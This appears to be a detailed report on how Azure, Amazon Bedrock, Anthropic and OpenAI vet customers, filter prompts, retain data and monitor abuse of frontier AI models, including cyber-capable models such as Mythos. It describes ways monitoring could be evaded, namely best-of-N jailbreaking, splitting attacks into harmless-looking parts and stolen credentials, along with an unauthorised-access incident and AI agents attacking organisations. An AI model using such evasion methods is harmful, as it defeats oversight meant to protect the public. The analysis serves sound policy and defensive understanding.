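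Any customer can adjust how severe material must be before a filter blocks it. The insurer might do this if the filters keep blocking summaries of claims files that describe assaults and road accidents. It would need Microsoft's approval only to turn the filters partly or fully off. A company that sorts hate speech for a social network could have good reason to ask for that, because it needs the model to read the material the filters are meant to block.

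If Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it stops storing the customer's prompts and outputs for human review. Microsoft offers this to customers who handle highly sensitive or confidential data, or who have no right to let Microsoft's staff read their data. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that nobody outside the firm will see their documents.

Modified monitoring does not guarantee zero data retention, because some optional features store conversation histories or uploaded files for the model to use later. According to Microsoft, this data stays in the customer's own part of Azure until the customer deletes it. A law firm that wants nothing kept would have to get its application approved and also avoid those features.

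Microsoft offers both exemptions only to managed customers (those that work directly with a Microsoft account team) and to customers in an eligible programme. It also has requirements that the rules don't list, and warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring.

In July 2025, Microsoft was not accepting requests to become a managed customer, but other companies could submit the same forms and wait to hear about any programme they might join. Microsoft rejected applications sent from personal email addresses. Applicants could expect a reply within 5 to 10 business days, or longer in some cases. These details come from the same page that still listed all of Azure OpenAI as restricted, so the waiting time may also be out of date.

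In item 16 of the application for modified monitoring, the customer pledges to put systems and measures in place to make its use comply with Microsoft's code of conduct. In *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*, Eight (2025), a user of Microsoft's support forum, wanted to keep company data from being stored for up to 30 days but got stuck on this item, not knowing what kind of systems to name.

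Microsoft offers customers some help with this. In March 2024 it released a preview of a tool that shows customers how the content filters perform on their traffic and which of their users may be abusing the service (Qiyang, 2024, *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*). The insurer could use it to find a policyholder who keeps trying to misuse its chatbot. Otherwise, Microsoft would see the insurer's account but might have little idea which of the insurer's users was responsible.

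An approved customer can check that the exemption is in force by looking at the settings of its Azure resource. When storage for abuse monitoring is off, the settings include an entry called ContentLogging with the value "false". Otherwise, the entry doesn't appear. Microsoft describes the check as applying to the approved subscription, a unit Azure uses for billing and administration, so a large company could have one subscription with modified monitoring and others with the usual kind.

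### From a flagged prompt to suspension

Without an exemption, misuse passes through several stages before anyone loses access. If an employee used the insurer's OpenAI model to write phishing emails, classifiers would first rate the severity of any harmful text or images. Their results would go to the content filters, which act immediately, and to the abuse monitoring system.

That system then scores the pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the problem is growing and whether it looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to trick the model into ignoring its rules, raise the score because they suggest intent. Dozens of requests to imitate a bank's login page would probably count for much more than one odd request about a password reset.

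When the score or the classifiers indicate possible abuse, Microsoft may sample the prompts and outputs for review. By default, another AI model reviews the sample to check whether the earlier systems were right. The monitoring system doesn't store the prompts and outputs reviewed this way.

A Microsoft employee may review a case if the automated review is unavailable or can't assess a complicated case with enough confidence. Reviewers can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it by request number from a secured workstation, after a manager approves access each time. The stored text stays in the geography where the customer set up its service. For customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), the reviewers also work in the EEA. This would matter to a Dutch insurer even if it had chosen a global deployment, in which the model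 may process prompts elsewhere.

If the review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain, or to fix the problem and keep it from happening again. The insurer might reply that it has dismissed the employee and restricted who can use the tool. If the customer does nothing, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access. In severe cases it can do this without first giving the customer a chance to respond. Microsoft doesn't publish the scores that trigger each step.

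For a customer with modified monitoring, Microsoft stores no prompts for human review, but it may still have AI models check prompts and answers in real time. If the models detect possible severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can slow or suspend the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the risk of abuse.

Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. The system could miss abuse or flag an innocent customer. In a dispute, the customer would probably hold the only complete record. The law firm would have to search its own logs for the requests that caused the warning, which is difficult if it also deletes those logs to protect its clients.

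A customer can also be approved for both exemptions. Its filters would then block less, or nothing, and no Microsoft employee could read its stored prompts. In its description of the monitoring, Microsoft doesn't explain whether the classifiers still supply the abuse scores when a customer has turned off the filters. If they don't, the automated checks would have much less information to use.

### What OpenAI learns

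Microsoft promises that prompts, outputs and training data are not available to OpenAI, and that the models on Azure don't interact with OpenAI's services. Microsoft employees review flagged content from these models, whereas Anthropic reviews flagged content from Claude on Foundry.

Microsoft's promise covers customers' content but doesn't mention abuse scores, the names of suspended customers or general accounts of how criminals are using the models. Microsoft could share such information with OpenAI without handing over any prompts, though its published rules for the service don't mention doing so. By contrast, Amazon's 2024 terms for Claude explicitly provided for notices to Anthropic about harmful content.

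This matters most when a customer moves from Azure to OpenAI. If Microsoft suspended the phishing employee's own company account, the employee could apply to OpenAI directly, and OpenAI's selective identity checks might not catch the connection. OpenAI would have no prompts from Azure to compare with the new account's. It would also have more trouble learning from attacks on its model, such as a new jailbreak that worked on Azure for weeks, unless Microsoft described the attack or someone also tried it on OpenAI's service.

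### Monitoring in place of vetting

There is a good case for what Microsoft has done. Under the old scheme, it judged customers before they had sent any prompts. An applicant could select a permitted purpose and then do something else, so approval was weak evidence of how a customer would behave. Repeated attempts to break the model's rules are much better evidence, and Microsoft can collect it without delaying every harmless customer.

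The timing fits this explanation. Microsoft added AI review of prompts to its documentation on 18 November 2024, at most a few months after it dropped general registration. Microsoft hasn't linked the two changes, but cheaper review of live traffic would have made it easier to accept customers without vetting them first.

Reviewing customers who want less monitoring is also sensible, because Microsoft will have fewer chances to catch misuse later. An account team should already know roughly what a managed customer does. Hospitals and law firms have legitimate reasons to keep their files from Microsoft's staff, and they would be easier to trace and have more to lose than a criminal with a new account.

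But managed status mainly shows that Microsoft knows the customer, not that all the customer's employees and the users of its products are honest. Anyone who steals credentials from an exempt account also gets its lighter monitoring. The rule also disadvantages small organisations. A two-lawyer firm may hold files as confidential as a large firm's, but without an account team or a place in an eligible programme, it can't stop Microsoft from storing its prompts for review.

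The main weakness in the oversight of ordinary customers is that Microsoft acts after misuse has started. Emailing a warning and giving the customer a chance to fix the problem suits a company whose chatbot attracts a few abusive users, but it is less useful against someone who needs the model for only one afternoon. Because ordinary customers do not have to register, someone who is suspended can also return more easily with another Azure account, though Azure's account and payment checks may still make this harder.

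How serious this is depends on what the model can do. Monitoring that relies on detecting repeated abuse works best when each request can do only limited harm. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity risk. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them. An attacker might need only one such flaw.

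Azure's content filters are on by default and the model may refuse, so customers with open access won't necessarily get these attacks on request. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the safeguards are good enough, because Microsoft's descriptions of its monitoring don't include how much abuse it catches or how long that takes. For a model this capable, checking customers' identities would still be worth some delay, because it would make it harder for a suspended attacker to return and would give investigators a name.

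Microsoft had such a check available when it released GPT-6 Astra through the Limited Access Program. Eleven days later, it opened the model to everyone without explaining why. A restriction that short could equally have been meant to manage demand at launch or to improve safety.

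## Models sold only to approved organisations: Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models

Microsoft restricted GPT-6 Astra for eleven days, but Anthropic has kept its Mythos models off general sale since April 2026. OpenAI also keeps the models it trains for cybersecurity off general sale. A company that wants one of these models through a cloud platform must first get the model provider's approval, even if it has been a cloud customer for years.

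### One model in two versions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with no plans to release it generally. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker break into or disrupt a system), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

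Defenders and attackers often ask these models for the same thing. A security team may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. A criminal could send an identical request, and a classifier that is given only the text can't reliably distinguish the two. The model provider can either block the request for everyone, which hampers defenders, or check the identity of the customer making it.

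Anthropic does both by offering the model in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June, blocked some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the November pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model. Fable's buyers lose little for most work. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards.

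Mythos still has safeguards. A customer approved for cybersecurity work can't use it freely for biology, and Anthropic forbids some uses to everyone, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

Anthropic also sells some of Mythos's capabilities without giving customers direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can prompt the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished result such as a patch. Since 21 August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to use Mythos to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask Mythos to write an attack.

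### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first distributed Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it launched with eleven partners. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which would sell the model to others, were among them and used it to look for flaws in their own software. The other partners included Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

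Most organisations couldn't apply for access to Claude Mythos Preview, although open-source maintainers could do so through a separate Anthropic programme. On Bedrock, Amazon limited the model to an initial list of approved organisations. AWS told customers in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that their account team would contact them if they were on the list. Amazon and Anthropic presented the cautious release as a joint approach but didn't explain which of them made the final decision on each organisation.

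In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries. Later that month, the company won US approval to restore some access to Mythos 5 after a suspension, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported. By then Anthropic was consulting the government as well as the cloud providers when it chose customers.

### The unauthorised access of April 2026

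Two weeks after the launch of Glasswing, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), the group got in partly through the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. It also used leaked information about Anthropic's practices to work out where to find the model.

Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The remaining details come from Bloomberg's unnamed source, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source also said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity.

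The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic or Amazon chose a bad customer. But the same kind of breach could happen at any approved customer, because an organisation can pass every check and still employ someone who shares a login. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* drew a similar lesson about relying on vendors' environments rather than technical controls.

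Monitoring prompts for signs of hacking might not have caught the group either. If its members really avoided cybersecurity tasks, their prompts may have looked harmless. Anthropic or the contractor would have had a better chance of noticing them by checking who was signing in and from which devices.

### Applying for Mythos

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to let a much wider set of security teams apply for Mythos. Until then, the programme had only loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, with safeguards that vary by tier. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the highest tier.

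| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

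The Dutch insurer's security team would probably need only Defense Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the insurer would have to pass Anthropic's usual identity checks and describe its security work. It would also have to attest that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December, it would need phishing-resistant authentication.

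If the insurer had its own red team, a group that attacks the company's systems to test them, it could apply for the second tier with more evidence. It would name the team and its leader, give a rough headcount and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It would also need proof of an established security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Evidence of the team's skill would be required too, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

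If the insurer hired outside testers instead, the testing firm would have to apply. A small firm without industry accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. The firm would then need a second approval before using Claude for clients. Anthropic grants this approval separately for each service. The firm's clients may not prompt the model themselves.

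These requirements address part of the problem that the April incident exposed, though Anthropic hasn't linked them to it. In the two higher tiers, an organisation may give access only to members of the team it named, and it must attest that it runs background checks and uses devices under its own control. These rules would make it harder to share a login with friends from an online forum, but Anthropic mostly relies on the customer to enforce them. It verifies the applicant and the organisation, but its guide doesn't mention checking the identity of each team member.

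Biomedical researchers have a separate route. In August, Fable still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic was working with the US government on a way for life scientists to use Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. By November, researchers could apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Who decides

Amazon formally sets the access conditions on Bedrock, but customers get the verification they need for Mythos from Anthropic. Anthropic decides on applications for Defense and Red Team Access, and reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. A Dutch operator of an interbank payment system could therefore depend on a foreign government's view of whether it should have the strongest tools for testing its defences.

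The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists factors other than weak evidence that count against an applicant. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access, a risk it also cited to explain its rule on Chinese ownership. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

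Axios described selective access as a new source of power in cybersecurity, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. This objection was stronger in June, when most organisations could only wait for an invitation. A small testing firm can now see what evidence it needs, and can reapply seven days after a refusal. But the same company still writes the criteria, judges the evidence and sells the product, and its guide lists no outside body to which rejected applicants can appeal.

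### Linking the approval to a cloud account

To apply, a cloud customer has to open a free Anthropic account, even if it will never buy from Anthropic directly, and then link its cloud account in Anthropic's Verification Portal. On AWS, the insurer would enter its 12-digit account number and use a link or command from Anthropic to create a role, which is a set of permissions, inside that account. Creating the role shows that the applicant is an administrator of the account, which is much stronger evidence than a name typed into Bedrock's use-case form.

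After approval, the insurer turns on its tier for the linked account. It gets access to Mythos about five business days later. Customers that have a committed contract with Anthropic must also complete a short form and accept a private offer in the cloud's marketplace.

Linking gives Anthropic a verified company name for a particular cloud account, which it otherwise lacks on Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic can also withdraw the approval at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, presumably without asking the cloud company to close the customer's whole account.

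The Bedrock form lets the insurer's parent company extend approval to all its subsidiaries at once. Here, it would have to link each AWS account individually, up to ten. It wouldn't need a new application for each account, so it could still add the debt collector's account without describing the debt collector's work. The main protection would be the rule that members may use their access only for internal security work.

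Anthropic can enforce limits on users more directly on its own platform than on cloud platforms. An administrator there assigns the approval to a workspace and adds the approved people. If the organisation exceeds its user limit, every assigned workspace loses access until the number of users falls, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. The instructions for cloud customers don't describe a similar user count. On Bedrock, the customer's own administrators are responsible for enforcing the limit.

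Those administrators also have to keep the promise about API keys. Bedrock lets customers create long-term keys, and Anthropic warns that a key without an expiry date never stops working. A developer who created one for Mythos would break the seven-day rule. An administrator can block long-term keys across the company, but the blocking policy has to cover both of Bedrock's endpoints.

The clouds also differ in what Anthropic can review. By default, members of the programme must let Anthropic keep their prompts and have people review the ones its systems flag. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged prompts, so only customers with an exemption from Anthropic's retention rules can join there. As a result, Anthropic doesn't keep the prompts of Bedrock members, even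 though the programme exists partly to let it watch for misuse. Anthropic is working to admit other Bedrock customers.

### OpenAI's Daybreak models on Bedrock

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak Access (also called Trusted Access for Cyber), has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some general-purpose models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and covers work such as writing attacks to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

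Both tiers came to Bedrock on 11 August 2026. Amazon offers one model in each: GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards in Blue, and GPT-5.6 Cyber in Red. OpenAI's own service offers more models, including the newer GPT-6 Cyber for Red customers that get further approval.

Customers who buy OpenAI's cyber models through Amazon still need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI requires them to enrol in Daybreak Access before they can use either tier through Bedrock (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). Amazon tells interested customers to contact OpenAI or their AWS account team, so it can help them apply. The two companies' announcements don't explain how Amazon learns of OpenAI's decision.

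OpenAI's review of an organisation starts with a form, *Request Daybreak Access*, in which the company asks for identification and professional uses, and whether the work is for a government. It may then have Persona, which also checks identities for Anthropic, verify the business. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that OpenAI then checks for itself whether the customer is eligible and suitable. OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about the evidence it considers sufficient, so an applicant for Red has a harder time judging its chances in advance.

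Individuals can get only the Blue tier through the normal application, and OpenAI requires stronger proof at sign-in from them than from most customers. They must verify their identity and use a physical security key, a small device that confirms logins. For organisations, OpenAI may check the organisation instead of verifying each person. A freelance researcher may therefore face a more personal check than an employee of a large bank using the same tier.

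After an organisation is approved, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for a particular project on OpenAI's API. An organisation with Daybreak Red must also make employees use its central login system. On Bedrock, each Daybreak version has its own model name, so the insurer's administrator could use AWS permissions to give only the security team access to Daybreak Blue and keep everyone else on the ordinary version of Sol.

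The Bedrock version differs most in monitoring. Amazon says both models are designed so that nobody can access customers' prompts or outputs, and customers don't have to share data with OpenAI. AWS automatically processes traffic that its classifiers flag and keeps it for up to 30 days, though customers can ask it to keep nothing (AWS, 2026). OpenAI therefore approves customers but can't inspect how they use its most sensitive models on Bedrock.

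Anthropic keeps most Bedrock customers out of its programme because people can't review flagged prompts there. OpenAI faces the same limitation but accepts vetting combined with automated checks. Its approach gets the tools to more defenders, many of whom can't let outsiders read about unfixed flaws in their systems. But vetting offers little protection once someone has stolen an approved customer's credentials, and an automated system may struggle to tell the thief's attack from the customer's authorised test. A human reviewer could at least compare the target with the systems the customer had permission to attack. Anthropic's caution therefore seems better justified for models built to find and exploit flaws.

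OpenAI itself doesn't expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and treats them as an addition to its other safeguards.

### Compared with a use-case form

Both programmes ask for much more than the form that Amazon requires for most Claude models on bedrock-runtime.

| | Bedrock's form for Claude | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak, for organisations |
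|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The customer types in a name and website | Persona verifies the business and the applicant | Persona may verify the business |
| Purpose | Free text, with no evidence | A description; proof of security work for the higher tiers | A description, which OpenAI assesses |
| Named users | None | A named team and a cap in the higher tiers | A list of approved users |
| Time limit | None | No published end date | No published end date |
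| Withdrawal | No procedure in the form | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time | No procedure in the onboarding guide |

Approvals in both programmes have no end date, which is a weakness. A red team's leader may leave, or a new owner may buy the company, and the approval would stay in place. Both providers have changed their conditions for existing members. For example, OpenAI gave individuals until 1 October to start using hardware keys, and Anthropic's stricter sign-in rules for Defense Access take effect in December. These changes make members improve their security, but they don't require organisations to prove again that they still do the work they described. A yearly renewal would require that, though it would add some paperwork.

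## The 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable on Bedrock

Anthropic vets the organisations that use Mythos but puts Claude Fable on general sale, on the condition that every prompt and output be stored for about 30 days so that automated systems can search for signs of misuse. This was a large change for Bedrock when Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, because Amazon had told customers that it stored nothing.

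### Abuse detection before Fable

In April 2026, Amazon's abuse detection on Bedrock was entirely automated. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, classifiers checked prompts and outputs and labelled each with a type of harm and a confidence level. Amazon then searched these results for likely violations and recurring behaviour. It didn't share prompts with model providers, though it could send them anonymised figures from the classifiers.

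If an employee of the Dutch insurer had written phishing emails with Claude Opus that month, Amazon might have seen dozens of results marked as fraud from one account. Anthropic might have learned that fraud was rising among Opus users on Bedrock, but it could not have identified the customer responsible from anonymised figures.

Amazon could then email the address on the AWS account and ask about the customer's use. It could suspend access to Bedrock if the customer didn't reply or was unwilling or unable to follow the rules. The insurer could search its own records and report what it found, but a criminal could make up an explanation, and Amazon would have had no prompts to check it against.

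Amazon changed its terms shortly before Fable's launch. ConductAtlas compared the 29 May and 1 June versions and found that the later one allows inputs and outputs to be stored for up to 30 days for abuse detection.

### From Anthropic's review to Amazon's

On 9 June, AWS told customers that they had to opt in to data sharing before they could use Fable 5. The setting, called provider_data_share, allowed Amazon to keep prompts and outputs and share them with Anthropic. Anthropic required 30 days of storage and human review. Amazon warned in its launch post that, after a customer opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

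However, a shorter launch notice from AWS (2026) described Bedrock as keeping customers' data within AWS infrastructure. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, pointed out that week in Securosis' *aws destroyed the value proposition for bedrock* that Anthropic's help pages also described the stored data as staying in AWS. Farris suggested that the conflicting accounts could both be true if the text sat on Amazon's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Neither company had given customers a clear answer in writing.

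The rule had been in use for only three days when Amazon withdrew Fable at Anthropic's request, following a US government directive. The rule was unchanged when the model returned. A Classmethod developer tested Fable 5 on the bedrock-mantle endpoint on 5 July and found that it still accepted only the provider_data_share setting (Classmethod, *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock*, 2026).

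By 1 September, when Fable 5.1 came out, Amazon had added a setting called aws_review, under which its own staff do the human review and the text stays inside AWS. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes switching a test account from the old setting to the new one that day. A week later, AWS (2026) still called aws_review new and described provider_data_share as a legacy mode. Amazon therefore took over the review sometime between 5 July and 1 September, probably with the release of Fable 5.1.

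It is unclear whether Anthropic ever received prompts under the first rule. Amazon's current documentation states that Bedrock doesn't share content with model providers "today", but that doesn't show whether it did so in June or July.

### What Amazon keeps now

Amazon keeps all traffic to Fable for up to 30 days and later searches it with automated systems. According to the November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's staff may also review traffic that a classifier has flagged. Amazon's separate retention page is broader and allows review "on any request". A customer whose lawyers must approve the arrangement would be wise to assume the broader version applies.

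Amazon stores the text in the region that processed the request, which may matter more to European customers than who reviews it. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists only global routing for calls from European regions, so a request from the Netherlands could be processed and stored in any region in the world that runs the model. American customers can keep requests within the United States. The Dutch insurer may have chosen Bedrock because it could process claims files inside the EU, but it loses that assurance if it uses Fable 5.

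Fable's real-time classifiers also run on Bedrock. When they block a request, the customer's software receives a refusal that includes the restriction category. Amazon can later use the stored text to find misuse that the classifiers missed.

Amazon still emails customers about possible violations. It may suspend access to one model or all of Bedrock if a customer breaks the rules or doesn't respond. For Fable, Amazon can now compare the customer's explanation with the flagged prompts, which it could not do in April. An insurer whose AWS notices go to an unread mailbox could lose access over an incident it could easily have explained.

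### The four retention modes

Customers permit storage by choosing a retention mode. The table lists the modes from least to most permissive, as described in the current version of AWS's *Data retention*.

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| none | Amazon stores nothing and shares nothing |
| default | Amazon follows the model's own retention policy and may keep text to prevent abuse; the model provider doesn't receive it |
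| aws_review | Amazon may keep the text and have its staff review it |
| provider_data_share | Originally, sharing with the model provider; now Amazon treats it in the same way as aws_review |

Every model has a minimum mode, which is aws_review for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If the customer's mode is lower, Bedrock rejects the request, and bedrock-mantle also lists the model as unavailable.

A mode that permits retention doesn't make Amazon store everything. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts all four modes, including `none`, so Amazon keeps nothing that a customer sends to it, even from an account set to `aws_review`. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention*, from June, omitted `none` from the modes for Opus 4.8 and described Amazon as retaining data sent to the model, although the same page stated that nothing would change for models older than Fable 5.

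A customer can set a mode for an account in one AWS region or for a project, a subdivision of an account that exists only on bedrock-mantle. New accounts and projects start with the value "inherit", which means the customer hasn't chosen a mode at that level. Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first mode it finds.

Suppose the insurer uses `bedrock-mantle` in Virginia, the only region where that endpoint offers Fable 5. It sets the account to `none`, leaves its claims project on `inherit`, and sets its software-testing project to `aws_review`.

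| Project | Project's setting | Mode that applies | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims summaries | inherit | none, from the account | Works; Amazon stores nothing | Blocked |
| Software testing | aws_review | aws_review, from the project | Works; Amazon stores nothing | Works; Amazon keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it |

If an administrator later changed the account to `aws_review`, the claims project would inherit that mode, and its developers could start sending claims files to Fable. The insurer can prevent this by setting the project to `none`. Classmethod found in July that Fable is blocked when the account and project are both set to `inherit`, so a customer can't start using Fable until someone changes a setting.

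Fable 5.2, the newest model, is harder to isolate because it runs only on the bedrock-runtime endpoint. Requests to that endpoint don't belong to projects, so the account's setting applies to all of them. To use the model for software testing alone, the insurer would need a separate AWS account or permissions that block the claims team from using it.

Customers also have to change the right setting. Classmethod's account had been on provider_data_share for bedrock-runtime since June, but in July it was still on inherit for bedrock-mantle because AWS managed the two separately. In *Bedrock*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, Raman_Varma reported an error about the mode "default" after switching to provider_data_share. The reply explained that AWS determines the mode separately for each region.

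A company can use service control policies to stop its staff from changing the mode. One of Amazon's sample policies allows only the "none" mode. Another permits storage but forbids human review. Both block Fable, which requires permission for storage and human review.

### OpenAI's models on Bedrock

Amazon keeps much less of the traffic to OpenAI's models. Under the rule for the Daybreak models, it stores only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days. This rule covers every OpenAI model on Bedrock except four gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download.

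If the insurer sent 10,000 requests in a month and classifiers flagged five, Amazon would keep only those five if the model were OpenAI's, but all 10,000 if it were Fable. The OpenAI rule is far easier for a bank or hospital to accept, but it leaves Amazon with little context for the flagged requests. The five might come from a training exercise or from the middle of a break-in, and the requests before and after them would often show which.

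An attacker who splits a break-in into harmless-looking pieces may not trigger the classifier at all, in which case Amazon would keep nothing.

### The argument for keeping every request

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of misuse that is visible only across many requests. An attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

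This example doesn't fully justify storing the text. Many of the failed attempts would trigger a classifier, and Amazon could count the results for each account without keeping prompts, much as it did in April. Splitting an attack into parts is a better example, because each part may get a low score and the connection between them can be seen only in the text. Anthropic also mentions state espionage and data extortion, which can involve long campaigns of ordinary-looking work.

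According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic's September threat report described a campaign against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Monitoring that checked each request separately could easily have missed the connection between a credential stolen in one session and a login attempt in another.

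Stolen credentials are also a problem for the customer. If a thief used the insurer's key to write attack software, the misuse would come from the account of an honest company that had passed every check. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A sudden switch from processing claims files to scanning networks would stand out against a month of the insurer's normal traffic.

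The evidence supports keeping records for some period, but Anthropic hasn't shown that the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the company asks only for "a meaningful period of time". Anthropic hasn't published how much more misuse it finds with 30 days of records than with seven, or how often attackers escape detection by waiting more than 30 days. Those figures would help customers judge whether the retention rule is worth the loss of privacy, although publishing them could help attackers plan.

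### Objections from customers

Farris's main objection was that Bedrock was no longer a neutral intermediary between customers and model providers. Many regulated companies bought Claude there because Anthropic would never see their prompts. Farris argued that data sharing turned Bedrock into a version of Anthropic's own service with fewer features. This was a fair criticism of the rule as Amazon announced it in June, but Amazon has since taken over the review, which resolves most of the objection.

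The criticism of how Amazon introduced the rule is still reasonable. Security teams got no warning. Amazon's launch post included a ready-made command for turning on data sharing across an account, but Amazon published the policy for blocking it later, in a part of the documentation it didn't announce. Anyone with a suitable key could turn on sharing. On bedrock-mantle, AWS's audit logs recorded that change under a different source name from other Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alerts could miss it.

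InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that Amazon later advised customers to put Fable in its own project and leave their other work on zero retention. That was good advice for Fable 5, but it doesn't work for Fable 5.2, which can't be used through a project.

Farris also noted in June that customers had no explanation of how they would learn about a change to a model's retention policy. Amazon changed the policy within three months. The change gave customers more privacy, but accounts that had agreed to provider_data_share can stay on it because it ranks above aws_review. Although that setting no longer results in prompts being shared with Anthropic, those customers would already have given permission if Amazon resumed sharing. AWS recommends switching to aws_review but doesn't require it.

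Regulated customers had legal objections to the June rule. Anthropic would have become a sub-processor, a company that a customer's supplier uses to handle personal data. European customers would have had to revise their contracts and records and reconsider whether they had a legal basis for the processing. InfoQ quotes a German practitioner on Reddit who called the rule a deal breaker. Another commenter, who worked with health data, had an agreement with Amazon, as US law requires, but none with Anthropic.

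Review by Amazon probably removes the need for that second agreement, but Farris's concern about the CLOUD Act remains. The act lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, and Amazon is an American company too. The act already applied to Amazon in April, but Amazon had no stored prompts to hand over then. The risk comes from storing prompts for 30 days, whichever company reviews them.

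Some defenders of the rule replied that Anthropic wanted the data for safety checks rather than for training. Anthropic has said the same, and says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. This addresses the fear that a company's secrets might turn up in a future model's answers, but it doesn't help a law firm that has promised clients that outsiders won't read their files for any purpose.

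### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the records themselves. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and the three large cloud companies. Eight members of an association of major US financial institutions helped set the requirements, including who holds the data and the encryption keys. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy of letting customers store the data in August.

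If the insurer used EFS on Bedrock, its prompts and outputs would be stored in its own AWS account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems would search a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They would also look for stolen credentials and for AI agents that break into systems without being told to.

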